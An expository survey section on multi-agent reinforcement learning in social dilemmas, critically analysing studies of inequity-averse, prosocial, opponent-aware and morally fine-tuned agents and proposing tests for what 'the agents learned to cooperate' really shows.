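A term that changes the equilibria may also make learning easier, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, attribute part of the benefit of inequity aversion to better credit assignment, because the penalty gives agents earlier feedback about which actions cause harm later. Training a second group with the same term converted to policy-invariant shaping would help to separate the effects. If that group also cooperated once its estimates reflected the final subtraction,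 cooperation did not require the change in payoffs.

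## Experiments with inequity-averse and other prosocial learners

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues trained inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest. They attributed their results to both changed payoffs and easier learning, and their experiments provide some evidence on each. Later studies of prosocial rewards reused Cleanup.

### The two games and the learners

Five agents play each game. Each agent sees a 15-by-15 window around itself and can move, turn and fire a beam. It gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

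Every episode of Cleanup starts with slightly too much waste in the water for apples to grow, so no agent earns anything until one leaves the orchard to clean. Each agent does best by picking apples while others clean. In Harvest, an apple has a 0.5% chance per step of regrowing at a bare spot with one apple nearby, 2% with two and 5% with three or more. With none nearby, the spot stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

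Agents in both games can also fine each other. A successful shot lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Both losses are part of the extrinsic reward, so one fine cancels the group's reward from 51 apples.

To check that the games were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained agents in altered environments that forced them to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, for example, they stopped some agents from picking where apples were sparse. They then compared what one more cooperator and one more defector would earn for each number of other cooperators. Both games met their definition of a social dilemma. The comparison covers only policies trained this way, so it does not rule out a cooperative equilibrium among other policies, such as ones that fine anyone who picks too much.

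The agents learned independently, using A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Each agent had a neural network that chose actions and estimated future reward, and training made an action more likely when it turned out better than the estimate.

### Inequity aversion over time

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares what players earn in a single round. In a Markov game, one agent may eat an apple at step 10 and another at step 14, and a comparison at each step would find inequality both times. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards. Agent i has a running total, or trace, that fades over time:

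eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where rᵢ(t) is its extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast the trace fades. With N agents, the subjective reward is

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0),

where both sums run over the other agents j. As before, α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead.

Smoothing gives the weights a larger effect than they would have in a one-shot game, because the agent is penalized for the same apple at every step until the trace fades. If an agent is ahead of all the others and stays ahead, one more apple adds a penalty of β immediately, βγλ at the next step, and so on, for a discounted total of β/(1 − γ²λ). With γ = 0.99 and, for illustration, λ = 0.95, this is about 14.5β. Even the β of 0.05 that gave the strongest results would then cancel about 0.73 of the apple's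 reward of 1.

The agents can also see everyone's smoothed reward at each step. If the selfish agents trained without this information, the comparison reflects a difference in information as well as in reward.

The inequity-averse agents trained on the subjective reward u, which includes penalties for inequality, but the published scores use extrinsic reward and leave those penalties out. The main score, collective return, counts apples and subtracts fines. Other scores measure how equally the agents share the reward, how late in the episode they collect it and, in Cleanup, how much waste they remove.

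### What the agents learned

Advantageous inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues liken to guilt, led agents to cooperate in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and collective return was high. Most of the group had to be guilty for this to work, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. Disadvantageous inequity aversion, which they liken to envy, did not increase cooperation in this game.

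In Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. Envy helped much more, and a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that picked too much. The fines cancelled much of the gain, so collective return improved much less than the number of apples eaten.

An envious agent uses the beam because doing so can reduce its immediate loss from inequity. Suppose one agent has a trace of 10 and the other four, including the envious one, have traces of 0. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the envious agent loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 at that step. If it fines the leader, the leader's trace falls to −40 and its own to −1. Its loss is then about 5.2, made up of 1 for the shot, 3.75 because three agents are slightly ahead of it, and about 0.5 because it is ahead of the agent it fined. On extrinsic reward alone, the envious agent would have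 lost 1 immediately by firing and, at best, gained more apples later.

The two games also differ in what an agent has to learn. In Cleanup, a guilty agent soon learns that cleaning reduces its penalty, because it grows apples for others to eat. In Harvest, the penalty depends on a constantly changing arrangement of apples, so it gives only a noisy signal about restraint. A fine discourages over-picking directly because it is immediate, but it does not make cleaning more attractive.

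### Changed payoffs or better credit assignment

Hughes and colleagues write that inequity aversion changes the payoffs directly, by making defection less rewarding to a guilty agent, and indirectly, by motivating envious agents to fine defectors. They also argue that it improves temporal credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a later loss. A selfish agent in Harvest has to link picking an apple now to a bare field hundreds of steps later, while a penalty or a fine arrives much sooner.

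An appendix to the paper sets out the argument about payoffs for a large group. Over a short period, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d > c. If a fraction p of the group cooperates, a defector is p(d − c) ahead of the average. Guilt reduces its payoff to d − βp(d − c), while a cooperator, who is never ahead, still gets c. Cooperation is then the better choice when

βp > 1.

(The appendix uses α for guilt and β for envy. This section follows the main text, which does the reverse.) The appendix concludes that cooperation can sustain itself once enough agents cooperate. But p cannot exceed 1, so this is possible only if β is above 1. This matches the earlier rule that β must be at least the gain from defecting divided by the lead it creates, because here both are d − c. A β of 0.05 is far too small unless smoothing multiplies it by more than 20, which requires λ above about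 0.97 when γ = 0.99.

For envy, Hughes and colleagues instead assume in the appendix that envious agents fine defectors more than cooperators, so the payoff from defecting falls faster than the payoff from cooperating as the average payoff rises further above the cooperators' payoff. If k is the difference between these two rates, cooperation is better when k(1 − p) > 1. The equilibrium moves from no cooperators to a fraction 1 − 1/k of the group, or half when k = 2. The result depends on agents learning to fine the right targets, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge has to happen first.

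These calculations show a change in short-term best responses, although the appendix presents them as an account of better credit assignment. If credit assignment improves because cooperation is now rewarded in the short term, the improvement results from the changed payoffs.

Three small games in the same paper give the cleanest evidence that payoffs changed. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and one can press a button. In Dictate apples, the button sends all of that agent's remaining apples to the other room. Selfish agents did not press it. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although doing so could only lower their own extrinsic reward. In Take apples, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed the richer agent's apples, although they gained no apples by doing so. The other agent cannot respond, so better foresight about the extrinsic reward cannot explain either choice,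 and the added term must have changed which action was best.

The evidence for credit assignment comes from a test that delayed the penalty for inequality. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer helped in Harvest. A delayed penalty still counts toward the agent's total, reduced only by discounting. At γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps late keeps 37% of its value. With a short delay, the payoffs are therefore almost the same as with an immediate penalty, so if the benefit still disappears, these learners needed the signal at the right time. But the immediate and delayed penalties both changed the original payoffs, so the test doesn't show whether an immediate signal would have been enough if a later reward had cancelled the penalty.

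The Harvest groups with one envious agent are harder to classify. The other four agents learned from extrinsic reward alone, and their restraint makes sense under that reward because picking too much brought a fine of 50. The added term changed the payoffs of the agent that did the fining. A selfish agent might also gain from fining, since a shot lowers its reward by 1 and may protect apples that it can eat later. The term may therefore have created a cooperative equilibrium or helped the group reach one that already existed.

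### Mixed and uniform populations

All five agents in a guilty group have the same preferences. McKee and colleagues asked whether agents do better when their social preferences differ. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. A patch dies when an agent eats its last apple.

The agents learned from their extrinsic reward minus a penalty for deviating from a target reward angle. The penalty used smoothed rewards. In each game, all agents shared the same target in 12 populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. Another 80 populations were mixed, with targets drawn from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. The table gives average collective return and equality at the end of training. An equality score of 1 means that all agents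 earned the same.

| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
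| Mixed | 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

The paper implies that these scores use extrinsic reward, and the low equality of the 90° populations supports this reading. A target of 90° favors reward going to others, but when all 30 agents have this target, some of them still have to eat the apples. Most agents worked for the group, and a few collected nearly all the reward.

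A high total can hide such an outcome, so McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. Mixed populations had higher medians in both HarvestPatch (27.8 against 15.8) and Cleanup (14.4 against 4.2). Both differences were statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that diversity helps.

The design supports a weaker conclusion, because a strongly prosocial target short of 90° may explain the results as well as diversity does. The mixed populations that did best had means of 60° and 75°, and no uniform population had either target. At 45°, the only mean found in both groups, the mixed populations earned about 98 more in HarvestPatch, but their returns had a standard deviation of 236. In Cleanup, both kinds of population earned almost nothing at that mean. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a higher median in HarvestPatch when the mean was also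 high, but not in Cleanup.

Two other choices affect the comparison. The penalty weights were chosen for giving the highest returns in trial populations of 90° agents, which may have favoured that target. The 0° populations, the selfish baseline, did not train on the original reward either, because the formula reduces their reward whenever others earn. Early in training, they fined one another so often that returns were negative. They learned to stop, but never learned to clean or to spare the last apples reliably.

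The clearest result is that individual agents' behaviour changed by degrees with their payoffs. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game, with a mean target angle of 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets spared more last apples and kept further away from the others. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and more often left to clean while they could still see apples. The reward angles that agents experienced also rose with their targets, although they acted somewhat more selfishly than the targets implied.

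### Diverse partners for a selfish learner

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* tests a related idea, that agents with diverse preferences make better training partners. The partners learn from

rᵢ cos θ + r̄ sin θ,

where r̄ is the average reward of the others. Despite the paper's talk of a target distribution, this is a weighted sum with a weight of tan θ on the others' reward. The angles in the two-player games were −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°.

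One of these games is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, in which agents gather tokens for cooperation or defection before they meet. Angles of 60° and 75° correspond to weights of about 1.7 and 3.7, above the 2/3 at which cooperation dominates in a single round. At 0° and −15°, defection dominates. Partners trained at the two higher angles cooperated whatever the other agent did, and those trained at the two lower angles always defected.

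The researchers then froze the partners and trained a new agent against them on extrinsic reward alone. They tested this agent with unfamiliar players and compared it with one that had trained against selfish partners. The scores below also use extrinsic reward, rescaled so that the best agent in each test gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Game | Trained with diverse partners | Trained with selfish partners |
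|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms (five players) | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Training with diverse partners helped a new agent a little in the Stag Hunt. Selfish partners in that game all learned to defect, so an agent trained with them had no incentive to cooperate. The diverse group included both cooperators and defectors, and the new agent learned to respond to them differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, and the new agent defected against both.

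The paper's introduction claims better generalisation in dilemmas that involve equilibrium selection, but in Chicken, which is one of these, the agent trained with diverse partners did worse. All the scores are averages over only three training runs. The test also does not settle whether a mixed group earns more together than a uniform group with the same average preference, a question McKee and colleagues raised.

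### When shared rewards make learning harder

In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the terms that removed the most conflict between agents did not produce the most cooperation. Seven agents learned to play Cleanup in episodes of 100 steps, each with its own neural networks. Agent i was trained to maximise

log Vᵢ + w Σ log Vⱼ,

where V is an agent's expected discounted return, the sum runs over the other agents, and w is the weight on them. This is the logarithmic term described earlier, applied to long-run returns instead of the payoffs of a single round.

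At w = 1, every agent has the same objective. Xu and colleagues compared this version, which uses a logarithmic objective, with a utilitarian one, in which every agent tries to maximise the plain sum of returns. By the end of training, the logarithmic group ate about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. The utilitarian group ate about 40. Two of its agents did the harvesting, and the others cleaned or did nothing. Its Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for an equal split to 1 for extreme inequality, was near 0.8. These results are based on apples eaten, so they measure extrinsic reward, not the objective the agents trained on.

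The payoffs alone cannot explain why the utilitarian group did worse. Discounting aside, a group that maximises its total should prefer 120 apples to 40. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents received reward from others' harvests whatever they did, so they could not tell which of their actions had helped. Hughes and colleagues give a similar reason for not using joint reward as a baseline, and note that the problem grows with the number of agents.

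The same problem appeared within the logarithmic version when w varied. Results were best at w = 0.7. Agents did too little for the group at w = 0.2, and w = 1 was worst for both apples and equality. A weight of 1 makes cooperation dominant in the static prisoner's dilemma, but when agents are learning, a larger weight on others also adds noise to each agent's reward. A second algorithm did best at w = 0.5, although its training was very unstable.

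These results are preliminary. Xu and colleagues have no proof that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and the main algorithm departs from the theory behind it. They also say that seven agents put too little pressure on the supply of apples to test scarcity. The ranges on their main learning curves show variation within a moving window of training, so they do not measure how much separately trained groups would differ.

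### Moral rewards for language models

Researchers have also used prosocial rewards to train language models. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. The prompt contained the payoff table, both players' previous moves, and an instruction to choose "action1" or "action2" to score as many points as possible. Its wording stayed the same even when the training reward favoured something other than scoring the most points.

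Tennant and colleagues used four main rewards. The first was the model's own points. The second, which they call deontological because it enforces a rule, ignored points and gave a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated. The third, the utilitarian reward, was the sum of both players' points. The fourth combined the model's own points with the deontological penalty. Every version also penalised answers other than the two permitted actions.

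The next table compares the move that earns the most in the current round with what the models learned against a tit-for-tat opponent.

| Training reward | Best move after the opponent cooperated | Best move after the opponent defected | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Defect | Defect | To defect |
| Penalty only | Cooperate | Either | To cooperate in general, almost never defecting against a cooperator |
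| Both players' points | Cooperate | Cooperate | To cooperate |
| Own points and penalty | Cooperate | Defect | To cooperate and defect about equally often, while avoiding defection against a cooperator |

The changed payoffs account for most of this. When the reward is both players' points, cooperating adds 2 whatever the opponent does. When the reward is the model's own points plus the penalty, defecting gains 1 but brings a penalty of 3 if the opponent has just cooperated, so the best policy for a single round is tit-for-tat. When the reward is the penalty alone, both actions earn 0 against a defector, so the payoffs do not explain why models cooperated with defectors too. That behavior must have come from the learning process or from the original model.

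Training probably credited each answer with little more than the points from its own round, which would help explain why the models trained on their own points defected. Always defecting is a best response to tit-for-tat only when the discount factor γ is at most 1/3. At γ = 0.5, an agent would get 6 by cooperating steadily and 5 by always defecting. A selfish agent that looked further ahead could therefore have learned to cooperate with the same opponent without any moral reward.

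Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with renamed actions and an opponent that played at random. Their main score was moral regret, the difference between the maximum moral reward a model could have earned and the amount it earned. Moral regret is computed from the designer's reward, whereas collective return in Cleanup is computed from the game's own points. Low regret shows that a model acted in ways that score well under a moral reward, but not that either player earned more points.

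Models trained with the penalty rarely defected against cooperators in the new games. Those trained on both players' points cooperated almost regardless of the game, so they did worse in a coordination game where defection sometimes brings the higher joint total. They seem to have learned to cooperate rather than to compare joint payoffs. In another test that supports this interpretation, the researchers swapped the meanings of the two action names used in training, and the models' behaviour changed because they had tied their choices partly to the names.

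*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the new games are too similar to the training game to show that the moral framework generalises. It also objects that training on final answers ignores the reasoning behind them, and proposes training the reasoning itself.

Other projects train models to have moral preferences without rewarding each move. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes the best choices for a selfish and a morally motivated player in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate them. The payoff transformation therefore happens before training, when those choices are computed. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trains models with written constitutions based on consequentialist, deontological and virtue ethics, and measures how they perform on general safety tests. These models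 learn from stated principles, so there is no payoff table to compare before and after a transformation.

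## When "the agents learned to cooperate" is a fair description

Suppose two agents defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma before training and cooperate in every round afterwards. "The agents learned to cooperate" is a fair description of this change in behavior. Readers often take the phrase to mean more, and the stronger meanings need evidence beyond a learning curve.

### Three claims

In its weakest sense, "the agents learned to cooperate" means that they learned to act well on a subjective reward that already favours cooperation. This skill can be hard to acquire, as in Cleanup, where agents have to divide the work. The evidence for it is that the agents' reward rises during training and ends well above the reward from random play.

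The equilibrium claim is that the agents found a cooperative equilibrium of the original game. The evidence has to show that no agent could earn more extrinsic reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The agents may have trained with a prosocial term, as long as their final policies are still best responses to one another when that term is removed from the reward.

The enforcement claim is that the agents learned strategies that make cooperation more rewarding than defection for self-interested partners, usually by responding to defection in ways that lower the partner's reward. The evidence has to come from tests with partners that pursue extrinsic reward and did not train with the agents, including some that begin by defecting.

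The equilibrium claim can be true without the enforcement claim, and vice versa. Two agents that retaliate permanently are in equilibrium if they are patient enough, but a newcomer that defects in the first round can never win back their cooperation, so it has no reason to start cooperating. In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest experiment, one envious agent made restraint more rewarding for its four selfish partners, whether or not fining them was its own best response on extrinsic reward.

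### Four tests

Three hypothetical pairs of agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and γ = 0.9. The first pair was trained with a large weight on each other's reward and cooperates whatever happens. The second plays tit-for-tat, and agents in the third defect permanently once their partner defects. Every agent earns 3 per round, for a discounted total of 30, so the three pairs look identical as long as each agent plays only its own partner.

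One test trains a selfish best response to the learned policies. It freezes those policies, replaces one agent with a new learner that has no added reward term, and trains the newcomer until its extrinsic reward stops rising. It then compares the newcomer's reward with that of the replaced agent. Against an unconditional cooperator, the newcomer can earn 50 by always defecting, while its partner gets 0. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 14, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 26.3, and steady cooperation earns 30. Steady cooperation is also the best choice against a partner that retaliates permanently. If the newcomer finds nothing better than cooperating, a stronger learner still might, so the test should use several starting points and more than one algorithm.

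*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* includes a version of this test. In its prisoner's dilemma, the newcomer defected even against unconditional cooperators, so those partners had learned how to cooperate but gave a selfish agent no reason to do the same.

One test is to **remove the added reward term and continue training** all the agents. The unconditional cooperators can each gain 2 per round by defecting, so their cooperation should break down. The other two pairs have no such gain. The agents need to explore enough to discover a profitable defection, since otherwise they may keep cooperating only because they never try anything else. They also need time to update their estimates of future reward, which they learned under the old reward. A decline in cooperation doesn't always count against the equilibrium claim, because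 one exploratory defection can leave two permanent retaliators stuck in mutual defection.

**One test replaces some partners with selfish ones** that are already trained, and no agent learns during the test. The extrinsic rewards of both sides matter. A defector earns 14 against a tit-for-tat player, less than the 30 it could have earned by cooperating, so defection is the worse choice even though the tit-for-tat player earns only 9. Tit-for-tat also protects the agent that uses it, since an unconditional cooperator would earn 0 against the same defector.

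**Moving the agents to a new game** tests whether they still respond sensibly when the payoffs, the names of the actions or the setting change. Tennant and colleagues did this with their language models, and those rewarded in training for both players' points cooperated almost regardless of the new payoffs. An equilibrium is defined for one particular game, so the equilibrium claim doesn't imply any particular result on this test.

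| Test | Result if the agents have only a skill | Result if they are in an equilibrium of the original game | Result if their strategies make cooperation pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a selfish best response | The newcomer gains by defecting | The newcomer earns no more than the agent it replaced | The newcomer learns to cooperate, even if it starts by defecting |
| Remove the term and continue training | Cooperation fades where defection pays | Cooperation lasts unless exploration disturbs it | Cooperation lasts if enforcing it also pays the enforcer |
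| Replace some partners with selfish ones | The selfish partners earn more than they would by cooperating | A single selfish partner gains nothing; several may | The selfish partners earn less than they would by cooperating |
| Move the agents to a new game | Cooperation breaks down, or persists where it no longer helps | No prediction | Retaliation carries over if the new game allows it |

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

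The largest published use of the partner-replacement test is Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games from DeepMind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the physical game, called the substrate, from the other players in it. Researchers may train their agents on the substrate however they like, including with shared rewards. For the test, the agents stop learning and join a background population of bots they have never met. Their score is their average reward from the environment, excluding any terms their designers added in training.

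In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority and meet a few unfamiliar bots. In others they are a minority and have to fit in with the bots' habits. A third type fills every place with copies of one agent, to test what happens when everyone behaves the same way. An agent that only harvests while others clean would fail this test. Some of the bots behave conditionally, such as one in Clean Up (Melting Pot's version of Cleanup) that cleans only if other players do.

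Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial versions of three learning algorithms. The prosocial versions learned from the group's average reward. In the Stag Hunt, two of them did about as well as their selfish counterparts when playing among themselves, but came closer to random play with unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only learned to cooperate with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Selfish agents did better overall. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than random.

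*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) more than doubled the number of games, to over 50, and has more than 250 test scenarios. In its tests, prosocial agents again did worse overall and better in Clean Up, but this time they also did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. The reversal in the Stag Hunt has no single explanation, because the algorithms, the hardware and the scenarios had all changed. Scores of this kind also depend on who the strangers are, since an unconditional cooperator can outscore a defector among partners that reward cooperation.

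A Melting Pot score counts only the rewards of the tested agents, so an agent can raise it by exploiting the bots, and a high score is not by itself evidence of cooperation. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the bots' rewards, which were usually higher when the bots played with prosocial agents. In Chicken, the bots' average reward rose a lot, but the gains were spread slightly less evenly, probably because not every bot found a prosocial agent to exploit.

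The published scores can also mislead because they are scaled from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. If random play earned −100, defectors 0 and the best agent 5, the defectors would score about 0.95. Something like this happened in Coins, a game in which collecting the wrong coins hurts the other player. Every trained agent appeared to do well because random play did so badly, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

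Melting Pot also includes agents called exploiters, which train against the background bots to give a rough upper limit on the score in a scenario. Unlike the selfish newcomers in the best-response test, exploiters never play with the prosocial agents, so their reward does not show whether a selfish learner could take advantage of those agents.

Some researchers use Melting Pot's games without testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) turns four of the games into fully cooperative tasks by giving every agent the sum of all rewards, and evaluates the agents only with the partners they trained with. Its stated focus is cooperative performance, not generalisation to new partners. This design can support a claim about skill, which is all the paper needs to show that communication helps agents learn.

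### Cooperation without a prosocial term

Another line of research keeps the rewards as they are and changes how agents learn. An ordinary learner, which this literature calls naive, treats its partner's policy as fixed and adjusts its own to earn more. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed an agent, LOLA, that takes into account how its partner is about to learn. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected discounted payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes it to raise

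V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the step a naive partner would take next to increase its own payoff, and η is the step size. Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, so if the LOLA agent retaliates against defection, its partner's next step is towards cooperation, which raises V₁. A purely selfish agent can therefore benefit from retaliating, because this teaches the partner to cooperate.

Foerster and colleagues tested the LOLA learning rule in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. Over 50 training runs in which agents could compute their payoffs exactly, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Naive learners played it 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98. The LOLA agents learned a strategy that was already an equilibrium of the original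 game, since γ was 0.96 and tit-for-tat requires only 0.5 with these payoffs. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) credits LOLA with showing that self-interested agents can reach socially optimal outcomes in this game.

Foerster and colleagues also tried to exploit their agents. A naive learner paired with a LOLA agent averaged −1.54, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each, so a selfish partner does better by adopting LOLA too. An agent that anticipated LOLA's learning step got −1.17 against it, also worse than −1.04. These results support the enforcement claim for partners that learn by taking small steps toward higher payoff. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary could do better by searching all policies, as a full best-response test would require.

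Keeping the rewards unchanged does not guarantee that learning ends in an equilibrium. According to *COLA* (2022), later work showed that LOLA can move agents away from stable fixed points, to which ordinary learners would return after a small disturbance. The paper describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes it can influence a naive partner without having to adapt to the partner's influence. A designer who uses an opponent-aware method therefore still has to check whether the final policies form an equilibrium.

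Making cooperation pay for a partner can also be very unfair. An extortionate strategy, of a type that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, cooperates just often enough that the partner's best response is to cooperate all the time. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and an agent that cooperates with these probabilities:

- after mutual cooperation, 11/13
- after cooperating with a defector, 1/2
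- after defecting on a cooperator, 7/26
- after mutual defection, 0.

A partner that always cooperates with the extortionist earns about 1.91 per round in the long run, more than the 1 it would get by always defecting. The extortionist earns about 3.73 against that partner.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found such behaviour with the best-response test. They trained pairs of LOLA agents that looked ahead 20 of their partner's learning steps instead of one, and the pairs earned little. They then froze one policy and trained a new naive learner against it. The new learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms. So the pairs had earned little because both agents were trying to extort each other, not because they defected unconditionally.

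In the same paper, cooperation depended on who else was in training. Learning-aware agents, which watched their partners learn over many episodes, extorted naive learners. When two of these extortionists then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents reliably reached cooperation, even if the agents started by always defecting, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. Meulemans and colleagues explain that learning-aware agents have a reason to stop defecting when naive learners are present, and a reason to stop extorting when they face other extortionists.

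They also report that unconditional mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium in the mixed groups, although it always is one in the ordinary repeated game. The payoffs in each round are the same, but a learning-aware agent maximises its reward over a long series of episodes in which some partners update their policies, so it can also influence how they learn. Anyone who says that such agents found an equilibrium has to specify whether the partners' learning is part of the game.

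The approach also worked in a simplified two-player version of Cleanup, where agents can temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group earned more than agents trained with earlier methods, divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often. Hughes and colleagues needed a guilt penalty to get agents to clean, but their version had five players, so the results are not directly comparable.

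### One study, two kinds of cooperation

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the idea to language models. Opponent shaping means influencing how a partner learns, and is unrelated to reward shaping. The researchers used two copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2b-it, which chose their moves by producing a single word or letter. The naive copy updated its policy after every 20-round episode. The other copy, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour affected the partner's learning.

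In the Stag Hunt, both agents kept the same payoffs of 4 each for hunting together, 1 each for foraging together, 3 for foraging while the other hunts and 0 for hunting alone. Without a shaper, 90% of runs ended with both agents foraging, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, all runs ended with joint hunting, and both agents averaged about 3.96. Joint hunting was already an equilibrium, and changing how one agent learned was enough to lead both agents to it.

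Garcia Segura and colleagues also ran a version of the prisoner's dilemma that they call cooperative, in which they changed only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, raising it from 3 to 6. Comparing this version with their other runs shows what the reward and the learning method each contributed. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the shaper, or for the agent in its place.

| | Both agents are naive learners | One agent is a shaper |
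|---|---|---|
| **Original payoffs (3, 0, 4 and 1)** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| **Shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation raised to 6** | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

Only the combination of the higher payoff and shaping produced cooperation. The higher payoff alone changed nothing, because the partner still did better by defecting in any single round, and the best response to a defector was still to defect. Shaping alone led to near-total exploitation.

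"The agents learned to cooperate" means something different for each agent in that last cell. The partner learned from unchanged payoffs, so the shaper's behaviour must have led it to cooperate. This is some evidence for enforcement, though it comes from one small model. The shaper cooperated because the designers rewarded it for doing so. Its 5.88 is a subjective reward. The two averages imply that the agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds and that the shaper would have earned about 3.0 per round on the original payoffs, compared with the 3.96 it earned when it trained on those payoffs and exploited its partner. If the researchers removed the extra 3 and continued training, the shaper would probably go back to exploitation.

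The exploitation was not an equilibrium either. The partner averaged 0.10, although it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. It had learned a poor policy, which a learner that searched more widely should eventually abandon.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. In the resulting equilibrium, the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. Under this reward, the shaper gets 4 for cooperating with a defector and 2 for defecting too, so it has no reason to retaliate. A partner that can defect without consequences will do so. The bonus for mutual cooperation worked better because the shaper still gained more from defecting against a defector than from cooperating. A more generous reward can make an agent less able to get others to cooperate.

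### Whether there was a dilemma at all

Game theorists object to much of this language because, in standard theory, a payoff already includes everything a player cares about, such as fairness, guilt and other people's welfare. Garrido-Merchán points out that Osborne and Rubinstein's standard graduate textbook starts from each player's preferences and treats payoffs as a numerical representation of them. The game theorist Ken Binmore has been especially insistent on the implication that if two players would rather cooperate once everything they care about is counted, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and their cooperation does not solve one.

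The objection applies directly to agents that learn from the sum of both rewards. These agents have no incentive to defect, so the claim that they overcame a social dilemma relies on payoffs they were not trained on.

Experimenters can reply that they define an extrinsic reward before adding anything to it, and report their results in that reward. When Hughes and colleagues count apples and subtract fines, they leave the agents' guilt out of the score. It makes sense to say that the original rewards form a dilemma, and that the trained agents reached an outcome that is better for all of them by those rewards.

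This reply supports a claim about outcomes, but it does not show that the agents resolved a conflict between their interests, because the designer had weakened or removed that conflict before they learned anything. The reply also needs a reason to treat the extrinsic reward as special. In a simulation, the apple benefits no one, and the designer chooses both the reward of 1 for an apple and the 0.25 deducted for guilt.

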